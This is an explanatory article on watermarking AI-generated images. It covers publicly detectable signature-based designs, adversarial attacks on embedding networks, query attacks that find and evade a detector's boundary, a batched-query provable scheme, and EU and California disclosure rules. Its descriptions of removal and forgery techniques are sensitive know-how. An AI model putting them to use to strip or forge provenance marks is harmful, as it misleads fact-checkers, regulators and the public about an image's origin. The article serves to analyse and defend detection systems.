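In *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark*, Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues (2025) call a watermark publicly detectable only if its detection procedure contains no secrets, so that the owner can release it for unlimited use by anyone without harm. An online service that depends on hiding its detector does not qualify, even if it is free and open to all.

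Each yes-or-no answer gives an attacker at most one bit of information, and query attacks combine many answers to locate the detector's boundary. Even a single answer can help by showing whether a removal has worked. In the tests of *UnMarker*'s spectral attack, the detector for the most resistant scheme still found 43% of the marks. An attacker with access to the detector could check five differently altered versions of an image and post one in which it finds no mark. An ordinary user might make that many queries. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one version evades detection is 1 − 0.43⁵, or about 98.5%.

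### A design that could work in theory

Fairoze and colleagues asked whether a publicly detectable watermark could also be robust and unforgeable. They call a watermark robust if it survives ordinary edits, not counting deliberate attempts to remove it. They call it unforgeable if nobody without the owner's secret key can make the detector accept a new image, even if they know everything else about the system.

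The owner of a file can add a digital signature with a secret key, and anyone can verify it with the matching public key. But the signature fails if a single bit of the file changes, and adding a watermark changes the file.

Their simplest scheme avoids this by signing only part of the image. It ignores the lowest-order bit of every pixel value, so 100 and 101 count as the same number. It then signs the remaining bits and hides the signature in the ignored ones. No value changes by more than one level, so the PSNR is at least 48 decibels. Anyone can check this mark without being able to forge it, but saving the picture as a JPEG would destroy it.

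To make the mark robust, they replace the exact pixel values with an embedding, a short list of numbers that a neural network computes from the image. A suitable network gives similar embeddings to images that look alike. If ‖ means "followed by", the owner marks an image x in three steps:

e = Embed(x)

σ = Sign(secret key, e)

x′ = Encode(x, σ ‖ e)

The payload therefore contains both the embedding e and its signature σ. To check an image y, anyone can read σ and e from it and make two tests:

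Verify(public key, e, σ): the owner really signed e

Compare(e, Embed(y)): the signed embedding resembles that of y

The detector accepts the image only if it passes both the signature check and the comparison. Because the encoder and decoder are public, an attacker could read σ and e from a marked picture of a beach and put them into a picture of a riot. The signature would still be valid, but the comparison should fail because the two pictures look different.

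To fake the watermark, someone has to either forge a signature, which current cryptography makes infeasible, or find a collision, meaning a different-looking picture whose embedding matches a signed one. Fairoze and colleagues prove that the watermark is unforgeable if both are infeasible. The watermark also survives every edit that both the payload and the embedding survive. If the payload fails on 1% of edits and the embedding comparison fails on 2%, the watermark fails on at most about 3%.

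### The component nobody can build

The proof needs an embedding network that resists collisions even when the attacker has its weights. Fairoze and colleagues tested leading networks on pairs of photographs, some unrelated and some in which one was a heavily edited copy of the other. Without an attack, the networks separated the two kinds of pair very well, with an AUROC of 0.990 for the best version of DINOv2, a general-purpose network, and 0.986 for SSCD, which is designed to recognise copies.

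The researchers then used 20 steps of projected gradient descent to push the embeddings of copies apart and pull those of unrelated pictures together. When they changed each pixel value by at most 4 levels out of 255, SSCD's AUROC fell to 0.057, meaning it nearly always rated unrelated pictures as more alike than copies. Such perturbations can therefore help a forger pass the comparison or make a genuinely marked picture fail it.

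DINOv2 resisted the attack better, and networks that performed better on clean pictures tended to be harder to attack, though the trend was weak. Fairoze and colleagues hope that it continues as networks come closer to human vision. But they used one standard attack on every network, and attacks designed for a particular network would probably do more damage.

Apple had the same problem in 2021 with NeuralHash, an embedding network designed to help recognise known images of child sexual abuse. Because the network was on users' devices, researchers could study it, and they soon found ways to make unrelated images match.

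Payload size is another obstacle. According to Fairoze and colleagues, a compact signature at the usual level of security takes 384 bits, and the embedding needs space too. TrustMark can carry at most about 200 bits, and SynthID-O carries 136. Fairoze and colleagues consider this solvable, because the image could carry only a reference to a database that holds the signature and embedding. But nobody could then check an image while the database was offline.

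Even with a perfect embedding, an attacker could use the public decoder to work out how to destroy the payload. Fairoze and colleagues suggest that removal will become harder as robustness improves, because an ideal detector would accept every picture that looks the same as the marked one. An invisible post-hoc mark cannot reach this ideal, because the unmarked original looks the same but contains no payload. Their design would therefore suit a broadcaster that wants to prove its footage is genuine, where the attacker wants to add a mark, better than a company that wants its generated pictures to be recognisable, where the attacker wants to remove one.

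### Answers in batches

*Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (October 2026) keeps the detector secret and studies how much an attacker can learn from its answers. In its main threat model, the attacker must choose all the queries before seeing any answers. This restriction has some practical basis, because an attacker can divide a fixed list of queries among many accounts. An adaptive attack is much harder to divide up because each query depends on earlier answers.

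Batched answers are enough to break the earlier defence that mixes a generator's starting numbers with a secret matrix. The attacker adds random noise to a marked sample many times and keeps the noise patterns that made the detector miss the mark. These patterns are slightly biased towards the directions that the matrix hides, and a statistical method called independent component analysis can recover those directions. Stable Diffusion 2.1 has 16,384 starting numbers, and the researchers used 16,384² queries, or about 268 million, to attack it. The average cosine similarity between the recovered and true directions was between 0.87 and 0.99, depending on how many errors the detector tolerated.

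The calculation took about 23 hours on five graphics processors. Through an online service with the BOWS contest's limit of 3,000 queries a day, it would take about 245 years with one account, or three months with 1,000 accounts. The attacker has to do this only once, because every image uses the same matrix.

The new scheme gives each image its own random number, r, and a one-time matrix computed from r. Half of the starting numbers carry an encoded copy of r in their signs. The other half carry a secret string, which also depends on r and is scrambled by the one-time matrix. A long-term secret matrix then mixes the two halves. The detector reverses this mixing, reads r, rebuilds the one-time matrix and checks the secret string.

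The detector tolerates more errors in the half that carries r. An attacker who does not know the matrices cannot target particular signs, so a perturbation causes about the same share of errors in both halves, and the half with the lower tolerance fails first. A negative answer therefore reveals almost no information except about the one-time matrix, which the company never uses again. The proof requires a gap of about 3.7 percentage points between the two tolerances for 16,384 numbers.

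The guarantee compares a chosen change to the starting numbers with random noise:

chance of removal with a chosen change of L2 size ε ≤ chance with random noise of size √2 × ε, plus a negligible amount

The factor of √2 appears because the attacker might learn which directions belong to each half and put the whole change into one half. Random noise divides its squared size equally between the halves, so it has to be √2 times as large to have the same effect on one half. A targeted change can therefore be at most 1.41 times smaller than random noise, compared with about eleven times smaller in the earlier PRC example.

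In the formal model, however, the attacker finishes querying the detector before receiving the image to attack. Anyone with a public detector can query it about that image and adapt each query to the last answer, as HopSkipJump does. The paper sketches how an adaptive attacker could probably recover the one-time matrix and then the long-term one, and leaves a defence to future work. The theorem is also stated in terms of changes to the starting numbers, so it does not cover attacks that exploit errors in recovering those numbers from a picture.

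The scheme performed well in small tests. Its marks survived regeneration at all three strengths tried, and the detector found 93% of them after fairly heavy JPEG compression. A targeted attack with an L2 size of 30 removed 8% of the marks, the same share as random noise of that size. Marking took 0.1 seconds and decoding 0.2 seconds with Stable Diffusion 2.1, and 1.2 and 1.9 seconds with the larger SDXL. The scheme needs about 25% more memory than the earlier defence. As with other marks in the starting numbers, each check also requires running the generator in reverse.

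### What the law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI image generators to mark their output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as generated or manipulated. Their methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as technically feasible. According to the European Commission's guide *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December for those already on the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act Commission confirms transparency code of practice as adequate*.

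*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply. It calls for signatories' images to carry both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Signatories must also provide free detection, and open it to the public if the public may encounter the images. They can do this by publishing a specification, distributing software or running an online service. Smaller companies may charge heavy users in some cases, but regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and independent researchers get free access with no volume limit.

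Under the code, marks should survive edits such as cropping, compression, screenshots, and printing and scanning. Companies also have to test against deliberate copying, removal and regeneration. But they decide which attacks are plausible, and the code sets no minimum detection rate. Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies can use their own.

By 2 February 2027, signatories also have to make their detectors work together. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, notes that fact-checkers currently have to upload an image by hand to each company's system. One permitted solution is to put a signpost in the image that anyone can read, like a publicly detectable mark, but that only tells people which detector to use. Under the code, the signpost must not weaken the image's other watermarks.

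California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026. It covered only generators with more than a million monthly users until 30 September, when another law, SB 1000, generally extended it to any generator that is publicly accessible in California (Morrison Foerster, *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements*, 2026). To the extent technically feasible, generated images must carry a hidden disclosure that names the provider and the system, gives the time of creation and includes a unique identifier. This disclosure must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with" (text of the law, reproduced by CalMatters, 2026).

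Providers must also offer a free public tool that checks for their own disclosures and that other software can query automatically. They may impose "reasonable limitations" on access to protect their systems or prevent malicious use. California and the EU therefore both generally expect a company to let the public query its detector, but neither requires the company to publish the detector itself.

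### Rate limits

The EU code encourages companies to limit how many queries a user can make. This slows an attack that needs 100,000 queries, but the query attack on HiDDeN needed only about 30 per image to produce fairly small changes. A limit strict enough to stop that attack would also inconvenience someone checking a holiday album, and an attacker can open more accounts.

Privacy rules make such evasion harder to stop. California bars providers from demanding more personal information than they strictly need to comply with the Act, so they may struggle to tell whether many accounts belong to one person. A service could instead look for the long series of nearly identical pictures that query attacks produce. But under the EU code, companies are to delete submitted content immediately after checking it. They may keep minimal data for security, such as traffic logs, but it is unclear whether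 that includes a short summary of each picture.

The free, unlimited access for journalists and researchers also makes their accounts valuable to an attacker. And no practical limit on queries stops someone who needs only a few to check whether they have removed the watermark.

### Signed metadata

The main standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA. A C2PA record describes a file's origin and edits, and contains a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. Anyone can verify the record with public keys, without learning anything that would help them forge another. C2PA therefore meets the strict definition of public detectability for files that keep their metadata.

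Like other metadata, the record is easy to delete or lose. Changing even one bit of the picture breaks its match with the hash, so websites that recompress images can detach the record by accident.

TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* describes C2PA's answer, which is to store a copy of the record elsewhere and use a watermark or fingerprint to find it again. The signature on the recovered record still proves who issued it, but the record's link to the picture is only as reliable as the watermark or fingerprint. If an attacker can copy a watermark onto another picture, a checker may find a genuine record that belongs to a different picture.

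### Matching against stored fingerprints

Fingerprinting, which Gowal and colleagues explored as a backup for SynthID, can use embeddings like these. Removing the watermark does not help an attacker avoid a match, because the match depends on what the picture looks like.

But the tests by Fairoze and colleagues also apply to fingerprints. An attacker with the embedding network can change a picture slightly so that it no longer matches its own fingerprint, or make an unrelated photograph match. Keeping the network private makes this harder, but an attacker can still exploit the answers a matching service gives. And a company can store only the images that pass through its own systems, so it misses pictures people make with an open generator on their own computers.

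Even a very low rate of false matches adds up over many comparisons. Suppose a company stores 100 billion fingerprints and each comparison has a one-in-a-trillion chance of a false match. A new photograph would then have about a 10% chance of falsely matching something in the database. A stricter matching rule would reduce false matches but miss more edited copies. The EU code makes fingerprinting optional and does not let companies rely on it alone.
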